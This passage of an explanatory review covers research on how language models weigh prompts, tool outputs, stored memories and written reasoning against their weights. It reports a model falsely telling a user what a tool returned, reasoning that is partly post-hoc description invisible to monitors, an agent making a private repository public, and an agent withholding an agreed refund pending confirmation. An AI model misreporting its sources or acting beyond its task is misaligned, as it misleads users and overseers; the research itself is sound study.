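Conflict did much more harm when a model had to answer from its weights and ignore the passage. GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported it and 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, but only 33.7% when a plausible one did. The drop to 33.7% isn't quite a fall in factual accuracy, because the plausible answers came from real sources that disagreed with each other, and a model that changed its answer may sometimes have been right to do so. But the results show that telling a model to ignore a passage doesn't reliably keep the passage from affecting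 its answer.

Knowledge stored in the weights also interfered when models were asked to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted what it had learned with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed. Sun and colleagues report the same pattern in every model, but the evidence for Mistral-7B is inconsistent. When a plausible passage contradicted what it had learned, its score fell from 65% to 29% in their main experiment but rose from 45% to 58% in a separate test of different instructions.

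In the "Three Regimes" test, by contrast, models told to use only the document always did. That test used a single sentence that stated the answer outright. Sun and colleagues used longer passages from which a model sometimes had to infer the answer, which may give the weights more influence over what it says.

Some tasks require a model to use both the prompt and its weights. In one, models had to recognise that the passage supported one answer and their own knowledge supported another, and select both. When the passage plausibly contradicted what they knew, Mistral-7B and the two OLMo2 models never did this correctly. Even when both answers were in the prompt, each supported by its own passage, these three models selected exactly the right pair about 1% of the time or less.

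Knowledge conflicts can also distort the scoring of such experiments, because researchers often use a language model as the judge. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes", but GPT-4o marked a matching answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On a small sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was 0.79 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Sun and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem.

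Conflicts this stark may be unusual in practice. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that they are rare in text that search systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models answer from their weights instead of the prompt. But Augenstein's group also found that prompts were less effective at overriding facts that change over time than facts that never change. This is unfortunate for designers, who most need the prompt to work when a fact has changed since training.

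### Attention heads that favour one source

Several researchers have looked for the components that determine which answer a model gives in these conflicts. For each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b, Yu and colleagues calculated how much the head added to the score for "London", the prompt's answer, and subtracted what it added to the score for "Warsaw", the memorised answer. They called heads that consistently favoured the prompt's answer *in-context heads* and those that favoured the memorised answer *memory heads*.

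They then changed the strength of individual heads. The largest effect came from multiplying the value vectors of one memory head by −0.7, which makes the head suppress the memorised capital instead of promoting it. Answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%.

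This head doesn't control reliance on memory in general. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on questions about other kinds of fact, such as which company made a product, both the memorised and the prompted answers became less common. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so it may just help the model recall places. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a similar head in GPT-2 small, whose weights can map a country's initial vector to some capital cities without processing by earlier layers.

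A head's role can also change with the prompt. Li and colleagues removed heads one at a time from Gemma-2b, first with a bare false statement about a capital as the prompt and then with a coherent passage supporting that statement. The table shows how removing each of four heads changed the probability of the false capital. These are the heads whose removal raised it most with the bare statement.

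| Head | Bare statement | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads worked against the prompt's answer when the prompt was the bare statement, but two of them supported it when the prompt was the coherent passage. A head's output depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, and a longer passage changes those vectors. Labels such as "memory head" therefore describe what a head does with a certain kind of prompt.

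The effects of several changes to a model don't simply add up. Li and colleagues tried removing attention heads to restore the true capital as the model's answer when a coherent passage contradicted it. The true capital's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 when they removed the one head whose removal helped most, and to 0.24 when they removed the best three. It was only 0.14 when they removed the best ten, probably because each removal changes what later heads receive.

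Their method, JuICE, is designed to avoid both problems. It selects only heads that have the desired effect with every kind of prompt tested. It then runs the model twice, saving the outputs of those heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so one change can't distort the next. JuICE could steer models towards either source, and it worked better than earlier methods in most tests. But like the simpler changes to heads, it leaves the losing answer in the weights.

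### Contradictions within the weights

The weights may also contain both answers if some training documents give Varga's birthplace as Tárnok and others as Győr. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by writing short biographies of 2,000 invented people and giving half of them a second biography that differed in one detail, such as the person's university. They trained one copy of a model on all the biographies and another on only the first biography of each person.

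In both copies of GPT-2 XL, the logit lens showed the prediction growing steadily more certain until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the prediction became more certain still in the copy without contradictions, but less certain in the other as a competing university gained probability. The other three models tested showed a similar pattern. Given the limits of the logit lens, this late split doesn't mean that the final layers store the two universities.

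Pham and colleagues also tried to change the conflicted model's answer by replacing the output of one attention layer with the other model's. At the best layer, this switched the answer to the other university or company in 21–67% of cases, depending on the model. For facts that do change or are open to dispute, the best layer succeeded in only 14–43% of cases. They found no single mechanism that settles such conflicts, and suggest that separate parts of the network may encode the competing answers. A developer who suppressed the parts that produce "Tárnok" could therefore leave those that produce "Győr" working.

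## Whether tool outputs decide the answer

A tool's output can conflict with information stored in the model's weights, just as any other text in the prompt can. When a user asks where Ilse Varga was born, the model writes a call to search the archive's corrected register. Software then inserts the result, "Győr", into the context, and the model writes its final answer.

Three things can go wrong. The search might return the birthplace of another Ilse Varga, and the model might repeat it even though its weights hold the right town. The search might return the right town, but the model might still answer "Tárnok", which is bypass. Or unrelated text might change the search call. For example, if the software has saved a note that this user hates waiting, the model might choose a quick search of an old index and never receive the correction.

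Researchers test whether a model uses a tool's output by changing the output and checking whether the answer changes to match. They test entries in a retrieval store the same way.

### Following a wrong result

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, controlled whether the tool was right. They took 542 factual questions with checked answers and prepared a plausible wrong answer to each. A model first had to answer from memory, giving its best guess if it was unsure. It then saw the question again with a tool's return, which contained either the checked answer or the wrong one. This gives four cases:

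| Model's own answer | Tool's return | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give that answer |
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool |
| Wrong | Wrong | Point out the disagreement and decline to answer |

One question was who played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH. A model correctly answered Harry Morgan from memory. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model answered Stevenson instead.

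The next table gives the results for four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights, as percentages of the relevant cases. The last column covers cases where the tool returned an error message instead of an answer.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool | Repeated a wrong tool when both were wrong | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
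| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| gemma-2-9b | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 73.9 |

The models followed the tool's output most of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong outputs, and none of the responses mentioned a conflict with the model's own knowledge. The model's earlier answer wasn't in the context, so the model would have had to recall the fact again to notice the disagreement.

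In a preliminary experiment, Varlamov and colleagues checked whether the model's own correct answer was still readable inside the network when the model went on to repeat the tool's wrong one. They used a method related to the logit lens and took the answer's best rank across a range of layers. In Llama, the correct answer typically ranked first in the whole vocabulary, while answers to other questions typically ranked around 421st. The result for gemma was similar, so both models repeated the tool's answer even though their own was readable. In Qwen, the model's own answer ranked around 26,000th.

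### When a model should follow its tool

Designers add a tool so that answers will follow it. The corrected register is useless if the model keeps answering "Tárnok". Whether following is also good judgement depends on how reliable each source is. Let r be the chance that the tool is right and c the chance that the model's memory is right on this question. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, then

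odds of the tool being right against memory being right = r(1 − c) / (c(1 − r))

If a tool is right 95% of the time and a model's memory is right 40% of the time, then when they disagree the odds are 0.57 to 0.02, or about 28 to 1, in favor of the tool. If the model's memory is 99% reliable on the question, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favor of memory. The tool's answer is more likely to be right whenever the tool is more reliable than memory on that question. A model that always follows a good tool will therefore do well overall, but it will discard its own answers even where its memory is more reliable.

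By this standard, some of the behaviour in MemToC was reasonable. The prompt gave no figure for the tool's reliability, and the models had to guess even when unsure. In a pilot that let Qwen say it didn't know, it declined to answer 104 of 107 questions. Some of the right answers that models abandoned were probably lucky guesses.

But Llama did better when Varlamov and colleagues prompted it to trust its own knowledge over the tool if it was confident, and otherwise to follow the tool. It kept right answers 32 percentage points more often, and followed the tool's right answers only 9 points less often. Llama must have had some usable information about which of its answers were right, but by default it made little use of that information.

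The new prompt also made Llama less cautious, with a 54-point drop in how often it declined to answer after a tool error. A different instruction, to point out any conflict and decline if in doubt, preserved that caution but reduced how often Llama followed a correct tool output from 88% to 24%.

### Training models to judge between sources

Varlamov and colleagues also tried two kinds of finetuning. Supervised finetuning trained each model to give the right answer, whether or not the tool had returned it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) showed the model a right and a wrong answer and trained it to prefer the right one. They trained each model on half the questions and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't memorize the test answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with a dash where there was no clear change.

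| Model | Supervised: kept right answer | Supervised: followed right tool | DPO: kept right answer | DPO: followed right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.3 | – | +5.8 | – |
| gemma-2-9b | +17.0 | +5.6 | +9.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | +5.9 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | +41.8 | −27.6 | +6.0 | −4.5 |

Llama and Gemma improved with both methods. Mistral's large gain from supervised finetuning came mostly from relying less on tools in general, and the model also became 57.7 percentage points less likely to decline after an error. Qwen became more likely to follow tool outputs, including wrong ones.

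Even the successes were modest, since Llama and gemma still abandoned most of their right answers. Models also declined to answer less often after tool errors in 19 of the 20 combinations of a model with a prompt or a kind of finetuning. Finetuning probably had this effect because every training example had an answer, so training never rewarded declining.

### Right results that don't change the answer

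Other experiments seem to show the opposite failure, in which models trust their memory over a correct tool output. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had seven models answer exam and mathematics questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. The two answers differed for 14.1% of questions with GPT-4o and for 83.2% with a small Llama model trained to use tools. The researchers also asked the models to settle these conflicts. When the tool-based answer was right, GPT-4o still preferred its memory about 42% of the time. Three models, including the small Llama, almost never preferred the tool's answer.

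This is weak evidence that models neglect tool outputs. The paper defines preference in more than one way, so it is unclear exactly what the 42% counts. The "tool" answers also reflect the model's own mistakes in choosing and using tools. Three models almost never preferred the tool, but when their two answers differed, the one from memory was right about 4 to 32 times as often as the tool-based one, so preferring memory was usually correct.

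A clearer case comes from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's 2026 system card, a report on the model's testing, describes an arithmetic task in which the tool returned 492 but the correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced which internal features had contributed to this output. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. Attention to the tool's result pushed the output towards 492, but attention to the earlier result had a stronger effect.

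The model's answer of 491 was correct, but its report of the tool's output was false. A user who trusted the answer because it seemed to come from the tool would have been wrong about its source, and only the log of the call could have shown this. Anthropic found no sign that the model planned to deceive when it wrote 491, although features related to deception became active just afterwards.

Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, looked for neglect in cancer treatment recommendations, where it could harm patients. Turk altered the records of 224 cancer cases and checked whether six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, changed their recommendations as expected. A model scored 1 for the expected change, 0.5 for mentioning the new information without acting on it, and 0 for no change. The table gives the lowest and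 highest average scores among the six models.

| Change to the record | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an earlier treatment that failed | 58.2% | 86.8% |
| Replaces the result of a tumour test | 32.6% | 52.3% |
| Deletes mentions of tumour tests | 22.5% | 40.6% |
| Changes whether the patient had surgery | 3.9% | 17.2% |

The first experiment put the whole record in the prompt. Turk then repeated the surgery test with 100 cases in which the models had to fetch sections of the record with a tool. Five of the six models scored 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points higher, but the best score was only 27.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5.0%, even though it fetched the same sections as the others.

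The models responded most to an added statement and much less to deletions. This may be because the alterations were often incomplete, rather than because of neglect. A program might delete an operation from the list of procedures while another section still implied that it had taken place. A sensible doctor would suspect a clerical error and leave the treatment unchanged, but a model that did the same would score 0. Medical professionals who checked a sample judged 29 of its 49 surgery examples medically incoherent. Turk reports that the models also failed on the coherent ones, but the sample included only about 20 of those. GPT-5.4's result still shows that a model can fetch a section without using it.

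### Retrieved memories that agents don't act on

Many agents also store facts from earlier sessions and retrieve them when they seem relevant. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether agents act on such facts. In one kind of task, a customer agreed on a refund in one session and revised the amount in another. In a later session the agent had to issue the refund, and only its memory contained the latest amount.

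GPT-4.1 mini, using a memory that retrieved passages by similarity of meaning, had the latest value in its context in 55 of these sessions, including sessions on similar tasks in other fields. It acted on that value in 30 of them and failed to in the other 25. The true number of failures may be a little lower, because the scoring program missed some cases where the agent wrote the value in a different format.

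The main problem was that the search often returned the old value next to the new one, with nothing to show which was later. The conflict is between two texts in the prompt, and the weights can't determine which refund is current. Memories that replaced the old value when a new one arrived avoided this problem. Agents using them completed 70–100% of the tasks with revised facts, compared with 35–70% for agents using retrieval. Combining the two worked less well than replacement alone, because retrieval brought the old values back.

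### Irrelevant memories that change the call

A stored memory can also affect a tool call to which it is irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 105 scenarios that combined a professional task with notes about the user's private life. In one, the user liked to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue. The agent might then set the tool's validation mode to "quick" when the task needed "comprehensive".

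Each scenario had a list of critical settings and a rule for when a value was worse than the one the model chose without any notes. The researchers measured

drift = share of settings made worse by biased notes − share made worse by neutral notes

Biased notes worsened 38–83% of the critical settings, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% for neutral notes about equally private matters. All eight models drifted, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

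These are worst cases, because a language model rewrote each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The notes also often shared words with the tool's settings, so Dabas and colleagues moved them to scenarios where there was no such overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%, so shared words explain only part of the effect.

Real tools can have the same weakness. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as vulnerable. When the researchers built scenarios for 50 of the flagged tools, 42 produced drift, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one example, the agent made a private code repository public even though health privacy law covered the project.

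In Llama-3.3-70B, the biased notes shifted activations in the same direction as a direct order to behave that way would have. Some memory systems make this easier by storing a remark about novels as a general preference for speed. The problem is that the model applies the notes to an unrelated decision, not that they contain more than their designers intended. If the model then faithfully follows the tool's output, it is following the result of a bad tool call.

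A model's weights can also supply part of a tool call. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents that research financial questions, reports that 26.7% of the web pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not appeared in its searches. The share was about half that for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and under 5% for every other model. Going straight to a well-known site can save time, but the addresses of these pages failed more often, partly because the models had made some of them up.

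### Task length, presentation and model

These results conflict less than they seem to. In MemToC, the tool returns a single short value that answers the question, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. In the clinical and memory experiments, the model has to choose among several pieces of text, some of which still support the old answer.

Longer tasks tend to contain more competing text, but length alone doesn't explain the failures. When Mishra and Mishra gave GPT-4.1 mini the full transcripts of earlier sessions, it had more to read than with retrieval, yet it completed 95–100% of the tasks in which facts had been revised. The transcripts were in order, which showed which value came last. With full transcripts, the model did less well on some tasks that needed several facts at once, completing 60% of those in customer support.

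Presentation strongly affects the results, as it did in the substitution tests on plain text. When Varlamov and colleagues described the same wrong value as a snippet from a document search instead of a tool's output, Qwen repeated it 35 points less often and Llama 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. Llama also followed right values 12 points less often, so it had become more suspicious in general rather than better at telling right values from wrong ones. Rewording the instructions shifted the rate at which a model kept its right answer by 7 to 15 points, enough to reverse the ranking of the models.

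The format of the answer can matter even more. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave frontier models a memory that had lost information but still contained an old, wrong number. When the models could answer in free text, they declined and never gave that number. When they had to fill in a numerical field with no way to decline, they gave the wrong number 72–100% of the time. Many tools have such required fields, so a model that declines to guess in conversation may still enter a wrong value when it acts as an agent.

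The effect of model size is less clear. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a tool that predicts a research paper's subject from its place in a citation network. Agents using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time, compared with 98% for agents using a 7-billion-weight model. Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference and note that another tool was more accurate for some papers, but these agents didn't have that tool. Without any tool, the larger model was much less accurate than the predictions it copied, so copying was sensible on average. However, in 83% of cases it made only one tool call and so never requested a score that indicates when the prediction may be wrong, which is better evidence of poor judgement.

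In MemToC's single test of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B kept 21% of its right answers when the tool's output was wrong, more than any of the smaller models. But it declined to answer after only 44% of tool errors, less often than any of them.

MemToC includes no proprietary models, so the evidence on frontier models comes from narrower tests, and some of it is encouraging. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which gives tools meaningless names and sometimes reshuffles the names, Gemini 3.5 Flash read its saved note on what each name meant and immediately made the right tool call. Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted its saved notes when the names seemed to have changed. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the models succeed.

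Mishra and Mishra also ran their customer-support test on two newer models. Like the older models, Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with retrieval, completing 75% of the tasks with revised facts, compared with 100% when new values replaced old ones. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% even with the full transcripts. It quoted the latest refund correctly but sometimes refused to pay it and asked for a supervisor to confirm, because the only record of the agreement was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. The benchmark scores this as a failure to use memory, but a company worried about fraud might prefer it.

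## Whether written reasoning carries the computation

Before an agent issues a refund or calls a tool, it usually writes some reasoning in a scratchpad. So might a model that has to work out whether Ilse Varga was born nearer to Budapest or to Vienna. This text could have three roles:

- As *computation*, it contains steps that the model has to write down to reach the answer.
- As *notes*, it keeps results that the model can use later, perhaps for another question about Varga.
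- As *description*, it presents a route to an answer that the model would have given anyway.

One passage can have several of these roles at once. If the model uses the text to compute its answer, a mistake in the text will probably lead to a wrong answer. If the text only describes the computation, it could be full of mistakes even when the answer is right, and it could look flawless even when the model guessed.

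Researchers can test whether written reasoning serves as computation, notes or mere description by altering the text. Deleting the reasoning just before the answer should hurt performance if the model is using it to compute the answer, and deleting older reasoning should hurt performance if the model relies on it as notes. If the text is only a description, deleting it should change nothing.

### What one token passes to the next

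Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a reasoning model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. If S is the text so far and M(S) is the token that the model adds, each step is simply

new S = S followed by M(S)

On this account, only the written tokens carry information from one step to the next, but they don't necessarily explain the computation. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from the ones before. The program could just as well add 10 to each number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would still compute the right numbers, but the text would mislead a human reader.

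The account is right in one sense. Software usually saves the key and value vectors from earlier positions so that the network needn't compute them again, but as Levy and colleagues point out, these vectors contain nothing the model couldn't recompute from the tokens. The earlier text determines everything except which token the program happens to pick next.

But the whiteboard analogy is incomplete, because the forgetful person has only the words on the board, whereas attention reads vectors that the network computed at every earlier position, in every layer. If the network retrieved "Tárnok" while processing Varga's name, a later position can use that result even if the word never appears in the text, and someone reading the scratchpad, who sees only the tokens, would miss it.

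The number of layers limits how many steps in sequence a model can take without writing. A result that layer 12 produces at one position is available to later positions only from layer 13 upwards, so each further unwritten step has to happen higher in the network. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each step of a problem takes four of them. The model can take eight steps before it runs out of layers. If it writes down the eighth result, that result enters the network again at the first layer, and the model can take eight more. A problem with twenty steps in sequence would need at least two written results. The question about Varga needs only two steps, so the model might not need its scratchpad.

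### Files that lock and unlock

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task that separates computation from notes. An agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program switches the lock on one file and names the file, but not its new state. The agent can always work out whether the file is locked from the messages, which stay in the prompt throughout.

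The models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before each command or give the command directly, using the same weights. When the models reasoned, Mouseli and Moayedi either kept the earlier reasoning in the prompt or removed it. They then measured

violation rate = attempts on locked files / all attempts to move or delete an available file

Qwen3-8B had a violation rate of 22.8% without reasoning and 1.4–2.3% with it, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4–4.8% with it. Writing new reasoning at each step lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the old reasoning as well lowered it by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

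Old reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, where keeping all of it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped more when models had to give a command directly. In a test of 400 saved decisions, it cut Qwen3.5-9B's violations from 39 to 5, but the model also became more cautious and made far fewer safe moves than with new reasoning.

Notes go out of date, however. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced a switch that locked it. Without new reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they weren't. New reasoning helped, but the model still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file had been switched before, and the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a rerun, labelling each announcement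 with its place in the sequence reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

Written reasoning helped Qwen3-8B mainly to leave locked files alone, rather than to keep track of which files were locked. Without reasoning, the model broke the rule on a log file 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the file's last stated value was "locked" and had not changed since, so the model could have read the correct value straight from the prompt.

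### What the reasoning has to contain

Written reasoning might help simply because the extra text gives the network more positions at which to compute. Research from 2024, cited by Mouseli and Moayedi, found that meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or special pause tokens, could sometimes replace the content of written reasoning. Filler lets a network do more computation in parallel, but because a dot records no result, filler can't extend a chain of steps beyond the number of layers.

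Filler didn't help these two models on this task. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts for each model and placed different text before the next command. The table shows the violation rate, with the numbers of violations and attempts in brackets.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% (21/43) | 40% (21/52) |
| Dots, as many as the model's reasoning had tokens | 47% (27/58) | 40% (21/53) |
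| Reasoning from a different episode | 82% (23/28) | 40% (10/25) |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32% (32/101) | 16% (20/128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% (3/52) | 4% (2/46) |

With the correct table, the models broke the rule less often per attempt, but they also tried to move many more files, so Qwen3-8B broke the rule more often in total. This fits the earlier finding that incorrect information about the state of the locks explains only some of the violations.

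In the strongest test, Mouseli and Moayedi gave a model reasoning that contradicted its prompt. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. When the prompt described the file as locked, Qwen3-8B never moved it in any of the 114 pairs using its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 using the reasoning from the unlocked version. With that same reasoning and a prompt that described the file as unlocked, it moved the file in 45 pairs, so changing the prompt made almost no difference. Results for Qwen3.5-9B were similar.

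The result was less consistent across models when the file's lock had changed since the start. Qwen3-8B still followed the exchanged reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the exchange. The exchange had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 without it.

The exchange alone doesn't prove that the reasoning is computation. If the text ends with a plan to move a certain file, the model may simply carry out that plan, whatever produced it. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks, the model's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. But the models chose much worse commands when they couldn't write out their reasoning, so they evidently hadn't reached the good decisions before writing. Together with the exchange, this is good evidence that the text carries computation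 in this task. The evidence comes from two small models by one developer, though, and the comparison between reasoning and answering directly doesn't keep the amount of computation equal.

The study also supports the objection to the whiteboard analogy. In runs without reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi kept the words of the prompt the same but replaced the activations at earlier positions with those from a version in which the file was locked. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, this moved the log probability of the command to move the file 57% of the way to its value in the locked version. The output changed even though the words on the whiteboard stayed the same, because the later layers used the activations as well as the words.

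### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

Other experiments found models that seem to have their answer long before they finish writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, made the model answer immediately, and had a monitor, another language model, judge whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

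Probes that read the activations at a single token did little better than chance, while probes that used attention to combine many positions worked well. A probe that reads one position at a time can therefore miss an early answer that is present in the activations.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

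These figures understate how much the text contributes on easy questions, because a probe that is already accurate at the first word can hardly improve, whatever the reasoning adds. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident gives better evidence. This cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so the models could answer correctly without much of the text.

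Even on easy questions, some of the reasoning reflects real changes. Sentences that reverse an earlier step or express a sudden realization occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, answers were readable earlier in larger models, probably because those models can recall more of the answers and have less to work out.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's eventual answer in its activations before the first word of reasoning. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 9 billion weights and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe was the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. They scored it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and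 1 is perfect. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.910 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 |

The probe was least able to predict answers before the model reasoned on logical deduction questions, which require combining several premises. This matches the difference between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*. But reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, even though the probe could usually predict those answers beforehand. Evidently, a model can lean towards an answer before it reasons and still benefit from reasoning.

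A readable answer can also change. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with misleading reasoning that supported the opposite answer. Every model then switched its answer in more than half of the cases, although the original answer had been almost perfectly readable in advance. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models could therefore usually reach their answer without the scratchpad, but misleading text in it could still change that answer.

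To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations. This changed the models' answers more often than adding an equally long vector in an unrelated direction. Some models then invented premises to fit their new answers. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. However, the researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those in the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had determined their answers before they began to write.

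The same limit applies to *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model's choice of whether to call a tool. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe could predict this choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. The prediction became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe's early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

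Adding or subtracting the "call a tool" direction throughout a run changed 11–79% of decisions at the highest strength tested. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally declined. With the direction added, it reasoned that it should use the tool and set the volume to 100.

The wording of a request often makes it obvious whether a tool fits, so the right baseline for the probe is a classifier that reads only the prompt. A high probe score may mean that the case was easy to judge from the prompt, leaving the model little need to deliberate.

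How a model was trained also affects when its decision becomes readable. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. They scored it with macro-F1, which gives both choices equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The original model scored 0.096 without reasoning, because it nearly always chose to speak, and 0.536 with reasoning. Its decision became readable only during the reasoning. Mendi and Bent then finetuned a copy to decide immediately. This copy scored 0.620, and its decision was already readable at the prompt, so finetuning had moved the decision out of the written reasoning. When they had the copy reason first, its score fell to 0.367.

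### A readable answer may not be a decision

A model often names several candidate answers in its scratchpad before settling on one. Just before it writes a candidate such as "Vienna", its activations must contain enough information to produce that word, even if the next sentence rules Vienna out. A probe for the final answer may therefore be partly detecting the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this by training two probes of the same design at the same positions. One was trained to predict the next candidate the model would mention, and the other to predict the model's final answer.

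The first experiment used only logic puzzles that had several named candidates and that the model eventually solved. The chosen positions were those where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one.

| Model | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

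The probe reliably predicted what the model was about to write, but it could barely predict the final answer any earlier. In Qwen3.5-4B, its accuracy on the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who measured only one token before could mistake a signal of the next word for evidence of an early decision.

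Han and colleagues also replaced the activation vector just before one candidate with the vector from just before another. The model then wrote the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the vector came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about as often as with no replacement. This experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that what a model is about to mention can be quite separate from what it will conclude.

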